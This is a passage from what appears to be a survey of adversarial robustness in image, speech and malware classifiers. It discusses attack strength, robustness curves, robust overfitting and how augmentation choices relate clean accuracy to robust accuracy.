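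DLR solves only the problem of scale and cannot correct a gradient that points the wrong way, so the ensemble also needs other search methods. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, add that AutoAttack gives no indication of how close its result is to the worst case. They built ensembles from a larger pool of attacks and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 models not used to select the attacks. With 4,000 queries per image, their ℓ2 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models, and their ℓ∞ ensemble did so on 10.

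### Budgets and robustness curves

The budget can hide a difference between models even when the attack is perfect. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify image x, or zero if it already does. Robust accuracy is then

ρ(ε) = share of test images with d(x) > ε.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed reporting robustness as a function of ε in this way, though it plotted error instead of accuracy. Accuracy curves for two models with the same clean accuracy start at the same point, ε = 0, and both reach zero when ε is large enough. The curves can differ only between those extremes, so two models that tie at 8/255 can still differ greatly at 1/255.

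The robustness curves of two models can also cross as the perturbation budget grows. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) proves that this can happen any number of times, even when both classifiers have perfect clean accuracy. Redgrave and Czajka found a crossing when they compared standard adversarial training with a gentler version that uses perturbations only just strong enough to cause an error. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the gentler version scored 72.8% at 1/255, against 68.3% for the standard one. The two almost tied at 4/255, and at 8/255 the gentler version scored 23.0% against 28.4%. It also had higher clean accuracy (79.5% against 74.4%), so choosing by clean accuracy would give the more robust network at small budgets and the less robust one at 8/255.

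Recent work confirms that robustness results depend heavily on the perturbation budget. Scionis and colleagues found that moving away from the standard budget changed the rank of 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places under ℓ2. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) found that face-recognition models lost between 0.31 and 5.4 points of robust accuracy for each percentage point of improvement in privacy, depending on the size of the perturbation.

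*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) compares two small networks trained to classify pictures of clothing, one adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2, on pixel values from 0 to 1. Under 20-step PGD with three restarts, their scores were similar at an attack budget of 0.1 (73.0% and 75.3%) but very different at 0.2 (8.4% and 68.2%).

Durgule also recorded the loss at each PGD step at ε = 0.1, where the two networks were about equally accurate. The loss curves were similar, as one would expect, so they do little to support his conclusion that loss curves do not reliably indicate robustness. The gradient directions were more informative. Even at ε = 0.1, the gradient changed direction much more between early steps in the network that was slightly more robust at that ε and far more robust at 0.2, so a steady gradient is not a sign of greater robustness.

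### Signs of a faulty test

Some results are impossible, or at least very unlikely, if an attack is working properly:

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One step beats many | Extra steps should improve the search | Label smoothing: 67.2% under FGSM, 74.8% under 20-step PGD |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | Knowing the model should help the attacker | Label smoothing: 8.2% under transferred PGD, 74.8% under direct PGD |
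| More steps still lower accuracy | The search ended too early | Feature Scattering: 60.6% after 10 steps, 46.1% after 20, 25.7% after 100 |
| Accuracy stays above zero at a huge budget | The attacker can erase the picture | Label Augmentation: 32.1% at ε = 0.3 |

Feature Scattering is a form of adversarial training with label smoothing, and these figures are from photographs of house numbers. *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (Amerehi and Healy, 2024) introduces Label Augmentation, which adds the name of the image operation, such as noise, to the training label. The CIFAR-10 network trained without Label Augmentation kept 5.2% accuracy under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3. Redgrave and Czajka's ordinary networks had no accuracy left at a tenth of that budget, so the 40-step attack probably missed adversarial examples for some images even on this baseline network.

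*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) recommends testing with no limit on how much the attacker can change each image. The attacker can then turn every image the same grey, so a working attack should reduce accuracy to 0%. With Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence, accuracy stayed above 0%.

*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a defence that passes these checks. Accuracy was 76.8% after one PGD step, 44.8% after 40 steps, and 70.1% on adversarial images transferred from another model. It fell steadily to 8.1% as the budget rose to 64/255, and to 0% when the budget was practically unlimited. Sampling 100,000 random points within the budget found no adversarial examples for images that PGD had failed to break. AutoAttack still lowered accuracy to 39.4%, which shows that PGD had missed some weaknesses even though the defence passed the checks.

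Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn against treating such a checklist as proof, because it does not cover every form of masking. Naseer and colleagues likewise found that Feature Scattering generally passed it. They argue that label smoothing itself makes the loss surface smooth near the training images, so a smooth surface is weak evidence too. Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for faults in the attack's progress, using six automatic indicators that they tried on more than 15 models. Carlini and colleagues ask testers to design an attack for the particular defence, because standard attacks with default settings may fail against new ones.

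### When small-budget gaps matter

A gap at 1/255 that survives strong attacks is a real difference between models. It matters if the attacker can't make larger changes, for example because a person also looks at the images and might notice them. Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people original and altered bird photographs and asked which had been altered. Participants almost always missed changes of 1/255, spotted those of 4/255 more often than not, and recognised more than 80% of those at 8/255. They knew that some images were altered and had seen examples, so a casual viewer would probably notice less.

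This reply has limits. An attacker who uploads pictures to an automatic filter may not care whether they look slightly grainy. For tasks like bird identification, where ordinary networks already fail at 1/255, an augmentation would have to improve robustness enormously to be useful. The reply is weaker still for gaps at budgets such as 0.5/255, where the changes are too small for an image file to store.

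### Which gaps have been re-tested

A stronger attack can only lower a model's measured robust accuracy, so the model with the higher robust accuracy in any comparison needs the closer check. If the gap between the models isn't real, that model's robust accuracy will fall under the stronger attack.

Stronger attacks have removed most of the robustness gains that label smoothing, the A1 to A3 recipes and the 2017 Mixup model seemed to give without adversarial training. Comparable tests are still missing for the gains that CutMix and SaliencyMix reported under FGSM, and for NoisyMix's 28-point lead over PixMix and the palm-vein results, which depend on PGD.

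The evidence that mixing reduces robustness is stronger. The CIFAR experiments relied mainly on 100-step PGD, which might have overestimated the robustness of the networks trained with classical augmentation, because hard labels allow extreme confidence, which makes gradients vanish. But the gradient-free roughness measurements support the same conclusion, as do the ImageNet tests by Tang and colleagues, which included AutoAttack.

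Researchers who combine augmentation with adversarial training have usually tested more thoroughly. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) and *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) both used AutoAttack and a second attack that tries many target classes. The latter also confirmed that accuracy fell gradually as the budget grew. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that accuracy levelled off between 500 and 1,000 attack steps and that gradient-free attacks were not significantly stronger than gradient-based ones. These models also keep substantial accuracy at 8/255, so the differences between them are not limited to tiny perturbations.

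## Experiments that vary augmentation in adversarial training

Adversarial training allows a fairer comparison of augmentation methods than standard training does. Under AutoAttack, a strong attack, at the standard budget of 8/255, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network typically classifies about half of the test images correctly, while an ordinary network classifies none correctly. Differences between augmentation methods can therefore appear in the adversarially trained networks' accuracy under attack.

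The procedure augments each image and then attacks the result. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* reports that attacking first worked much worse, because pasting parts of images together destroys the perturbation.

### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that extra epochs of adversarial training can make a network less robust on test images, whereas extra epochs of standard training rarely hurt test performance. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and tested it with ten-step PGD. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% soon after epoch 100, when the training schedule first reduced the size of the weight updates. It then fell to 48.6% even though the network kept improving on attacked training images, a pattern they called robust overfitting.

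Clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period. The table compares accuracies, converted from errors, at the most robust checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and at the end of training. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and budget | Clean, most robust checkpoint | Clean, end | PGD, most robust checkpoint | PGD, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 89.8% | 90.0% | 61.0% | 54.4% |
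| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 86.1% | 86.6% | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 88.7% | 89.0% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 52.7% | 54.1% | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 0.5 | 62.5% | 60.1% | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 63.0% | 49.5% | 37.3% | 14.5% |

In the first four rows, a developer choosing between the two checkpoints by clean accuracy would take the later one, gaining at most 1.4 points of clean accuracy and losing between 2.7 and 8.2 points of robust accuracy. In the last two rows both accuracies fell, so the checkpoint with higher clean accuracy was also the more robust one. Clean accuracy was higher at the end of training in eight of the 12 combinations of dataset, attack and training method that Rice and colleagues tested.

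The remedy is early stopping, which means measuring robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keeping the best checkpoint. A small held-out set is enough. With 1,000 images, the checkpoint chosen this way for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

Early stopping also changed what counts as progress. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, minimises

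L(θ, x, y) + β · max over permitted δ of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)),

where KL measures how far the prediction on the attacked image differs from the prediction on the clean one, and β sets the weight of that penalty. Its published robust accuracy of 56.6% had looked like a clear improvement on ordinary adversarial training. With early stopping, Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from the ordinary method, using the same network design and attack. An augmentation that beats only a fully trained baseline may therefore offer nothing that early stopping would not.

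### The dispute over AutoAugment

Rice and colleagues tried to reduce robust overfitting on the ResNet-18 with Cutout and Mixup. Both reduced it, but neither did better than early stopping. Combining either with early stopping hardly helped. The best Cutout checkpoint had 53.3% robust accuracy and the best Mixup checkpoint 53.7%. Cutout raised clean accuracy from 81.8% to 83.6% without a similar gain in robust accuracy. Only extra data made a large difference. With 500,000 added images labelled by another classifier, the best checkpoint had 82.8% clean and 59.8% robust accuracy.

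Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, viewed augmentation more favourably. They used AutoAugment, which combines colour and shape changes that an automatic search found to work well in standard training, along with flips, crops and Cutout. By the end of training, this had raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 100-step PGD from 44.9% to 55.2%, while clean accuracy rose only from 84.6% to 85.4%. But the baseline had overfitted by then. Its most robust checkpoint reached 52.7%, so the gain over early stopping was only 2.5 points.

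Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, repeated the test with AutoAttack, averaging three runs of each method:

| Augmentation | Clean, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | Clean, end | AutoAttack, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 82.50% | 48.21% | 83.99% | 42.46% |
| Cutout | 83.35% | 49.18% | 84.14% | 47.75% |
| CutMix | 82.47% | 49.73% | 81.51% | 48.09% |
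| AutoAugment | 83.41% | 49.15% | 84.04% | 48.71% |
| TrivialAugment | 81.68% | 48.83% | 82.26% | 48.62% |

They called AutoAugment's advantage a false security because its robust accuracy of 48.71% was barely above the baseline's 48.21%. But AutoAugment's figure comes from the end of training, and the baseline's comes from its best checkpoint. When both networks are trained to the end, their clean accuracies differ by 0.05 points (five test images), while their robust accuracies differ by 6.25 points (625 images). When both are stopped early, the robust accuracies differ by 0.94 points, which is not much larger than the variation between runs.

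Tack and colleagues were therefore right that AutoAugment prevents most robust overfitting. Li and Spratling were also right that it adds little to a network whose training stopped at the right time. Someone comparing finished networks without knowing when training stopped still faces the 6.25-point gap and can't detect it from clean accuracy.

The choice of attack matters for early stopping too. On a smaller network trained with AutoAugment, ten-step PGD selected a checkpoint with 42.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the final weights had 43.3%. PGD was more misleading for a variant of TRADES that Tack and colleagues tested, which added a penalty for differing predictions on two attacked versions of an image. Clean accuracy hardly changed, from 82.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy under PGD rose from 50.8% to 53.6%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.3% to 43.3%. The variant made unusually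 unconfident predictions, much like the label-smoothed networks for which PGD had given misleading results in standard training.

### CutMix with weight averaging

*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* got more out of augmentation by averaging the network's weights during training. After each update, the procedure adjusts a second set of weights,

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ,

with τ = 0.999, and uses θ′ for testing. The averaged network behaves roughly like an ensemble of recent versions of itself. An ensemble works best if its members are about equally good but make different mistakes. With crops alone, robust overfitting makes the later members worse. CutMix kept robust accuracy steady late in training, yet each of three checkpoints from one run still made, on average, 888 errors on the 10,000 test images that the other two did not.

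CutMix improved robust accuracy on all six networks tested when combined with weight averaging, but it was no better than cropping without averaging. The tests used CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, and the attack combined parts of AutoAttack with one that tries many target classes.

| Network | Clean, crops | Clean, CutMix | Robust, crops | Robust, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12% | 80.57% | 50.52% | 52.28% |
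| ResNet-34 | 84.68% | 83.35% | 52.52% | 54.80% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 84.32% | 86.09% | 54.44% | 57.50% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 86.02% | 87.25% | 57.17% | 60.07% |

The 60.07% was a record for networks trained without outside data. A developer choosing by clean accuracy would pick the more robust option for the WideResNets, but for the two ResNets would pick the less robust one, training without CutMix, because CutMix lowered their clean accuracy by 2.6 and 1.3 points. Their clean accuracy probably fell because the networks are too small to fit images that are both mixed and attacked.

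In standard training, CutMix made CIFAR networks easier to attack at small budgets. The opposite result in adversarial training suggests that an augmentation's effect on robustness depends on the rest of the training procedure. A developer can't assume that a method that reduces robustness in one setting will also reduce it in the other.

The same paper also tested other augmentations on the WideResNet-28-10, all with averaged weights:

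| Augmentation | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Crops only | 84.32% | 54.44% |
| RandAugment | 86.65% | 55.46% |
| AutoAugment | 86.51% | 55.68% |
| RandAugment without three operations | 86.30% | 56.51% |
| CutMix | 86.22% | 57.50% |

Crops come last in both clean accuracy and robustness, but the order of the other four by clean accuracy is exactly the reverse of their order by robustness. (The paper gives CutMix's clean accuracy as 86.09% in one table and 86.22% in others, which does not affect the order.) The four clean accuracies span less than 0.6 points, and each setting had only two training runs, so the reversal could be chance. Even so, such small differences in clean accuracy did not help identify the most robust network.

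The three omitted operations were inverting the colours, inverting only the bright pixels, and reducing the number of colour levels. Colour inversion was the most harmful, with robust accuracy 5 to 7 points below the median operation's. The paper suggests that adversarial training needs augmentations that preserve fine local detail. Cutout and CutMix preserve it within each patch, whereas Mixup blends the detail of two images across the whole picture.

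Extra data can also change the result. With 500,000 additional images, CutMix raised the WideResNet-28-10's clean accuracy from 89.42% to 89.90% but lowered its robust accuracy from 63.05% to 62.06%. CutMix improved both measures for the larger WideResNet-70-16.

Weight averaging does not remove the need for early stopping. In Li and Spratling's tests, a ResNet-18 trained with weight averaging, and with flips and crops as the only augmentation, had 79.2% clean and 49.2% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint. By the end of training, its clean accuracy had risen to 84.7% and its robust accuracy had fallen to 42.9%. Choosing between these two checkpoints by clean accuracy would therefore lower robust accuracy by 6.3 points.

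### Hardness and diversity

Li and Spratling then asked why some augmentations help adversarial training and others do not. They separated two properties that usually increase together. Hardness is how much an augmentation helps the attacker. They measured it with a network M that they had adversarially trained without augmentation:

hardness = robust accuracy of M on the original test images / robust accuracy of M on the augmented test images.

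The model M had 46.9% robust accuracy on the original images. An augmentation that reduces this to 30% has a hardness of about 1.56 (46.9 divided by 30). Diversity is how much the augmented versions vary.

They varied hardness alone by training a small WideResNet with one transformation at a time, at up to seven levels of hardness. For rotation, the levels ran from 3 to 31 degrees. They kept diversity low, for example by making Cutout blank the same place in every image. Each network saw augmented images half the time. The results are averages of five runs under 50-step PGD.

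Harder augmentation consistently reduced robust overfitting, but its effect on clean and robust accuracy depended on how hard it was. At low levels, some transformations raised both. At moderate levels, clean accuracy fell while robust accuracy kept rising. Beyond that, both fell because the network could no longer fit its training data well. Changes in clean accuracy therefore match the direction of changes in robust accuracy when augmentation is very mild or much too hard, but not at moderate levels. This may explain why papers report conflicting results, since the same augmentation can be moderate for one network and too hard for another. The best Cutout square was 8 pixels wide for the small WideResNet and 20 for the ResNet-18. AutoAugment, with fixed settings, lowered the small network's clean accuracy from 78.4% to 74.6% and its robust accuracy from 45.1% to 42.6%.

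The experiments varied the diversity of augmentation in three ways while keeping its average hardness about the same. Drawing from up to ten types of transformation, instead of using one or two, raised both clean and robust accuracy. Letting Cutout and crops fall anywhere in the image also raised both. Varying the strength of a transformation raised clean accuracy in almost every case, but it clearly improved robustness only for Cutout, crops and rotation. For the other transformations, a developer would see better clean accuracy and might wrongly expect better robustness.

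Li and Spratling acknowledge a weakness in the measure of hardness. Colour changes and sideways or vertical shifts did not follow the general pattern, and the main graphs leave them out. An augmentation can make test images easier to attack without making training images harder to fit, and the formula measures only the first effect. The single-transformation experiments also relied on PGD, although a separate comparison of combined augmentations used AutoAttack and gave similar results for hardness.

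Li and Spratling used these findings to design IDBH, an augmentation that combines flips, more varied crops, colour and shape changes, and random erasing. They tuned its strength for robustness. On the ResNet-18, a strong version reached 84.0% clean accuracy and 50.7% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint, and a weak version reached 85.0% and 50.3%. Both versions beat flips and crops on both measures, but the more accurate version was slightly less robust.

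With IDBH included, the rank correlation between clean and robust accuracy at the best checkpoints is about 0.64 for the seven options on the ResNet-18 and 0.89 for the six on the small WideResNet. Clean accuracy is a fair guide to robust accuracy in these two comparisons, provided that early stopping has removed the effect of overfitting.

### Cases where both accuracies rise

Clean accuracy works best as a guide when one option is plainly too weak. In *TASER*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and changed only the augmentation. They also tested their own penalty, TASER, which makes the network less sensitive in directions where the estimated density of the training images changes fastest. All robust accuracies are measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

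| Augmentation | TRADES, clean | TRADES, robust | With TASER, clean | With TASER, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 22.0% | 65.9% | 29.4% |
| Flips | 72.3% | 28.7% | 65.4% | 30.0% |
| Flips and crops | 74.1% | 34.4% | 61.9% | 25.7% |

Without the penalty, clean accuracy rose by 6.9 points and robust accuracy by 12.4. A separate TRADES run without augmentation had almost the same clean accuracy (67.1%) and a robust accuracy of 18.9%, so the robust gain is much larger than the likely variation between runs. Part of the gain probably comes from reduced robust overfitting, since the networks trained for 200 epochs.

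However, this comparison is little help in choosing between modern augmentations, which developers usually add to flips and crops. These networks are also weak by current standards. Even the best one is about 14 points less robust than Li and Spratling's ResNet-18 baseline at its best checkpoint.

Without augmentation, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 7.4 points, so choosing the network with higher clean accuracy would mean choosing the less robust one. With flips and crops, the penalty sharply lowered both accuracies, so the network with higher clean accuracy was also more robust. Kozyra and Reinert suggest this happened because the fixed model they used to estimate density did not suit augmented images, though their experiment cannot confirm this.

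Clean and robust accuracy can also both rise on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, CutMix with weight averaging raised the WideResNet-70-16's clean accuracy from 59.7% to 65.8% and its robust accuracy from 30.6% to 33.2%. On SVHN, IDBH raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 90.6% to 93.7% and its robust accuracy from 47.5% to 54.6%, compared with no augmentation.

### Differences caused by the loss or the data

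Changing the training loss can raise clean accuracy while lowering robust accuracy, even when the augmentation stays the same. Tack and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks with AutoAugment. The first, with no extra loss term, had 85.4% clean accuracy and 55.2% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. For the second, they added a penalty for differing predictions on two augmented versions of an image, as AugMix does, and got the highest clean accuracy of the three, 88.0%, but the lowest accuracy under attack, 53.1%. For the third, they attacked both versions before comparing the predictions, and got 86.5% and 56.4%.

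Clean accuracy and robustness conflicted more sharply in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Hyperspectral images record hundreds of narrow bands of light for each pixel, and classifiers use them to identify crops, soil or buildings from the air. The study compared ordinary adversarial training with versions that first trained on clean images, added a loss on clean images, or did both. On a dataset from Pavia, Italy, adding the clean loss raised clean accuracy only from 97.09% to 97.23% but reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 72.9% to 61.0%. On the Houston dataset, doing both raised clean accuracy from 92.5% to 95.8% but reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.5% to 3.6%.

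The most accurate version was not the most robust on any of the four datasets. The study also proposes an augmentation method for such images, but these differences come from the training loss and the pretraining. They are therefore evidence against relying on clean accuracy, but they do not show that augmentation causes the mismatch between accuracy and robustness.

Robust accuracy also depends on the images themselves. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 in ways that kept the meaning of every image, such as smoothing the digits or pushing pixel values towards their extremes. They trained and tested separate networks on each version. Clean accuracy after standard training was similar across the versions, but robust accuracy after adversarial training differed greatly.

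This differs from augmentation because the test images change too, and the two results come from differently trained networks. A developer who relies on published benchmarks, but whose own images differ from CIFAR-10 in contrast or sharpness, might reproduce a benchmark's clean accuracy and still get much lower robust accuracy.

### How large the gaps are

The largest gaps in standard training were much wider than those between augmentations here, but they occurred at budgets too small to matter in most applications:

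| Comparison | Budget (ℓ∞) and attack | Clean gap | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyMix and PixMix, standard training | 0.5/255, PGD | 0.3 points | 28.4 points |
| AutoAugment and crops, end of adversarial training | 8/255, AutoAttack | 0.05 points | 6.3 points |
| AutoAugment and crops, best checkpoints | 8/255, AutoAttack | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| CutMix and RandAugment, adversarial training with averaging | 8/255, combined attack | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |
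| Best and final checkpoints of one CIFAR-10 WideResNet | 8/255, PGD | 0.5 points | 8.2 points |

The gaps in robust accuracy between adversarially trained networks are smaller but persist under strong attacks at 8/255. With early stopping, a better augmentation typically adds one to four points of robust accuracy to a network that already uses flips and crops. Stopping at the wrong time can reduce robust accuracy by twice that amount, and leaving out adversarial training removes nearly all of it.

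## Evidence from security and safety applications

Most of the attacks described so far change every pixel by a small, fixed amount. Attackers outside image benchmarks face other limits. A malware author can alter a program heavily as long as it still does the same damage, and someone posting a banned picture can alter it visibly as long as viewers can still recognize what it shows. Clean accuracy was a good guide to robustness in some of these settings and a poor one in others.

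### Skin diagnosis

Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, trained networks to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin lesions. Such networks can learn misleading clues from the surroundings, such as skin tone or the ruler that a doctor has placed next to a worrying lesion. The CAMEO augmentation therefore leaves the lesion unchanged and repaints the skin around it in another tone. The researchers attacked four versions of one network with FGSM, using 342 test images, half of them melanomas:

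| Network | Real training images (other / melanoma) | Repainted images | Clean | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-Balanced | 774 / 774 | None | 84.8% | 21.3% | 8.5% | 37.7% | 50.0% |
| CAMEO | 774 / 774 | Both classes | 83.6% | 32.5% | 19.3% | 41.5% | 50.0% |
| CAMEO-Skewed | 6,224 / 774 | Melanoma only | 79.5% | 40.9% | 27.2% | 38.6% | 50.3% |
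| Base-Skewed | 6,224 / 774 | None | 74.3% | 34.5% | 15.8% | 44.7% | 50.0% |

Base-Balanced had the highest clean accuracy but the lowest accuracy at ε = 0.01, where CAMEO-Skewed had the highest. However, the two networks differ in more than augmentation. CAMEO-Skewed was also trained on eight times as many real images of other lesions.

Comparing networks trained on the same real images is fairer. CAMEO classified four fewer clean images correctly than Base-Balanced, a difference well within chance, but 37 more attacked images at ε = 0.01. When Attia and Mukherjee retrained both networks with five random seeds, CAMEO averaged slightly higher clean accuracy (83.6% against 82.7%), so the two are best treated as tied on that measure. In the other pair, repainting raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, so a developer choosing by clean accuracy would have picked the more robust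 network. Repainting also balanced the classes in that pair, which may explain part of the improvement.

Attia and Mukherjee conclude that clean accuracy and adversarial robustness are "orthogonal", which is a strong conclusion to draw from four networks and one single-step attack. The attack clearly failed at larger budgets, because accuracy rose again there, and true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. The 50% accuracy at ε = 0.10 is what a network would score by giving every image the same label, which suggests that the single step overshot. All four networks were trained with Mixup and label smoothing, which can mask gradients, so a stronger attack might change the ranking.

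The perturbation budgets are also small. Attia and Mukherjee measured ε after rescaling the images for the network. With the usual ImageNet scaling, an ε of 0.01 is a little over half a pixel intensity level.

### Content moderation

The best evidence in favour of clean accuracy comes from a test of visible changes to images. In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) altered ImageNet photographs in 22 ways that resemble tricks people have used against Google's image filters. Models could train on 19 of these obfuscations and were tested on the other three, which lay a coloured pattern over a grey version of the picture, reduce the contrast in parts of it, or place it at an angle inside another photograph. Models had to sort the pictures into 16 broad classes, such as dogs and boats, and an image counted as correct only if the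 model recognised it under all three of the test obfuscations.

The researchers tested 38 pretrained models. Among those from TensorFlow Hub, a public model collection, models with higher accuracy on ordinary ImageNet clearly tended to have higher worst-case accuracy on the held-out obfuscations. The vision transformer with the highest clean accuracy also had the highest worst-case accuracy, about 62%, so choosing from this collection by clean accuracy would have worked well.

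As in the surveys of published models, however, the pool mixes model sizes, designs and amounts of training data. Larger models of the same type did better, and in one family, models pretrained on a bigger dataset did too. The correlation therefore doesn't show that clean accuracy can identify the more robust of two networks that differ only in augmentation.

Stimberg and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks with seven kinds of augmentation: colour changes, AugMix, AutoAugment, RandAugment, random erasing, CutMix and Mixup. All seven improved worst-case accuracy, but only CutMix and Mixup helped against each of the three held-out obfuscations. Mixup helped the most by far. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, however, Mixup made networks more vulnerable to PGD.

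One likely reason for the reversal is that Mixup resembles some of the obfuscations. It blends two pictures, much as an attacker might lay one over another, and it was the most helpful augmentation against overlaid icons, photographs and text. CutMix did best where the obfuscation shrank a picture and put it on a different background. AugMix, which imitates milder changes, helped greatly with reduced contrast but not with pictures placed inside other photographs.

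The obfuscations also do not adapt to the model under test. The researchers tuned the strength of the obfuscations against one large network, checked that people could still recognise nearly all the pictures, and then used the same dataset for every model. This makes the benchmark more like a test of corruption robustness than like PGD, and clean accuracy was a good guide to corruption robustness in the ResNet-50 survey. An attacker who could query a particular filter and adjust the picture might produce a different ranking.

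Adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 made networks worse at recognising obfuscated images. Training on the 19 obfuscations set aside for training gave no protection against small pixel-level attacks. It slightly raised clean accuracy and worked well on those 19 obfuscations, but much less well on the held-out ones. A ResNet-200 trained on all 19 did worse on the held-out obfuscations than larger models trained on none of them.

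### Speech recognition

Speech recognition offers a more controlled comparison. In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) trained four recognisers on 100 hours of audiobook recordings. They trained each one three times, once without augmentation, once with small speed changes, and once with speed changes, background noise and echo together. They then ran a white-box attack that adds faint noise to a recording to make the recogniser output a sentence the attacker chose.

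The measure of clean performance was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken. An attack succeeded only if the recogniser produced the attacker's sentence exactly. A failed attack may still have spoiled the transcript, so subtracting the success rate from 100% does not give robust accuracy. Each cell shows the clean word error rate followed by the attack success rate, both from 300 recordings:

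| Recogniser | No augmentation | Speed | Speed, noise and echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2vec | 3.11% / 100.0% | 2.84% / 99.6% | 2.95% / 100.0% |
| Seq2seq 1 | 8.18% / 88.3% | 8.06% / 86.0% | 8.57% / 74.0% |
| Seq2seq 2 | 9.23% / 98.3% | 8.18% / 99.6% | 10.01% / 96.0% |
| Transformer | 9.90% / 100.0% | 9.29% / 100.0% | 8.51% / 100.0% |

For both Seq2seq recognisers, the version trained with noise and echo made the most errors on clean speech but was the hardest to attack. A developer choosing a version of Seq2seq 1 by word error rate would take the speed-only one and face 36 more successful attacks per 300 than with the noise-and-echo version. The two versions are almost equally good on clean speech, transcribing 214 and 213 of the 300 recordings without error.

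Success rates don't measure how much noise an attack needed. Attacks on Wav2vec succeeded almost every time, but the version trained with only speed augmentation required noise about 6 decibels louder than the version trained without augmentation did. The speed-only version also had the lowest word error rate of the three, so here the more accurate version was also harder to attack.

Pizzi and colleagues found no clear connection between clean performance and robustness across the four designs either. Wav2vec was by far the most accurate recogniser but almost always failed under attack, while Seq2seq 1 made nearly three times as many word errors and resisted best. Augmentation never made a recogniser much easier to attack, as Mixup and CutMix did for models on CIFAR images. Even with the most resistant version, the attacker could make the recogniser output the chosen sentence in 74% of attempts.

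### Malware detection

Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, tested whether randomly altering the programs in the training set protects a malware detector that reads raw bytes. They used 278,316 programs, about half of them malicious. The attackers had full knowledge of the detector but could change or add bytes only in ways that preserved a program's behaviour.

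Training on randomly transformed programs did not stop the attacks, even though two of the attacks used the same type of changes. Training on programs that an attack had altered to fool the detector worked much better, reducing the success rates of three attacks from 90% to 5%, from 26% to 6% and from 84% to 30%. Goodfellow and colleagues had found the same difference between training with random noise and adversarial training on handwritten digits. A detector that Lucas and colleagues trained against all three attacks resisted each one almost as well as a detector trained against that attack alone.

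Clean accuracy is also harder to interpret in this field, because missing a malicious program and blocking a harmless one have very different consequences. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, studied new malware families from which a detector has seen only five samples. The augmentation adds 50 artificial examples per family. These are points in the detector's internal representation rather than working programs, and they are placed near the points for harmless programs. Across 57 families, detection of newer samples rose from 89% to 98%, but the share of harmless programs wrongly flagged also rose, from below 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family.

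At a false-alarm rate of 8%, a detector would block 80 of every 1,000 harmless programs. Rullo points out that any classifier catches more harmful programs and blocks more harmless ones when its decision boundary moves towards the harmless class. Lowering the original detector's alarm threshold might therefore have achieved part of the gain without augmentation. Comparing the detectors at equal false-alarm rates would settle this. The 98% is also not a robust accuracy, because the test samples were real later variants and not programs altered to defeat this detector.

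Rullo also retrained the detector on programs that attacks had altered, and the variety of the examples mattered more than their number. Before retraining, the detector caught one out of ten test samples from one family. Retraining on five examples from one attack raised this to ten out of ten, while 49 examples from another attack raised it only to four. Li and Spratling had found a similar benefit from diversity in adversarial training on images.

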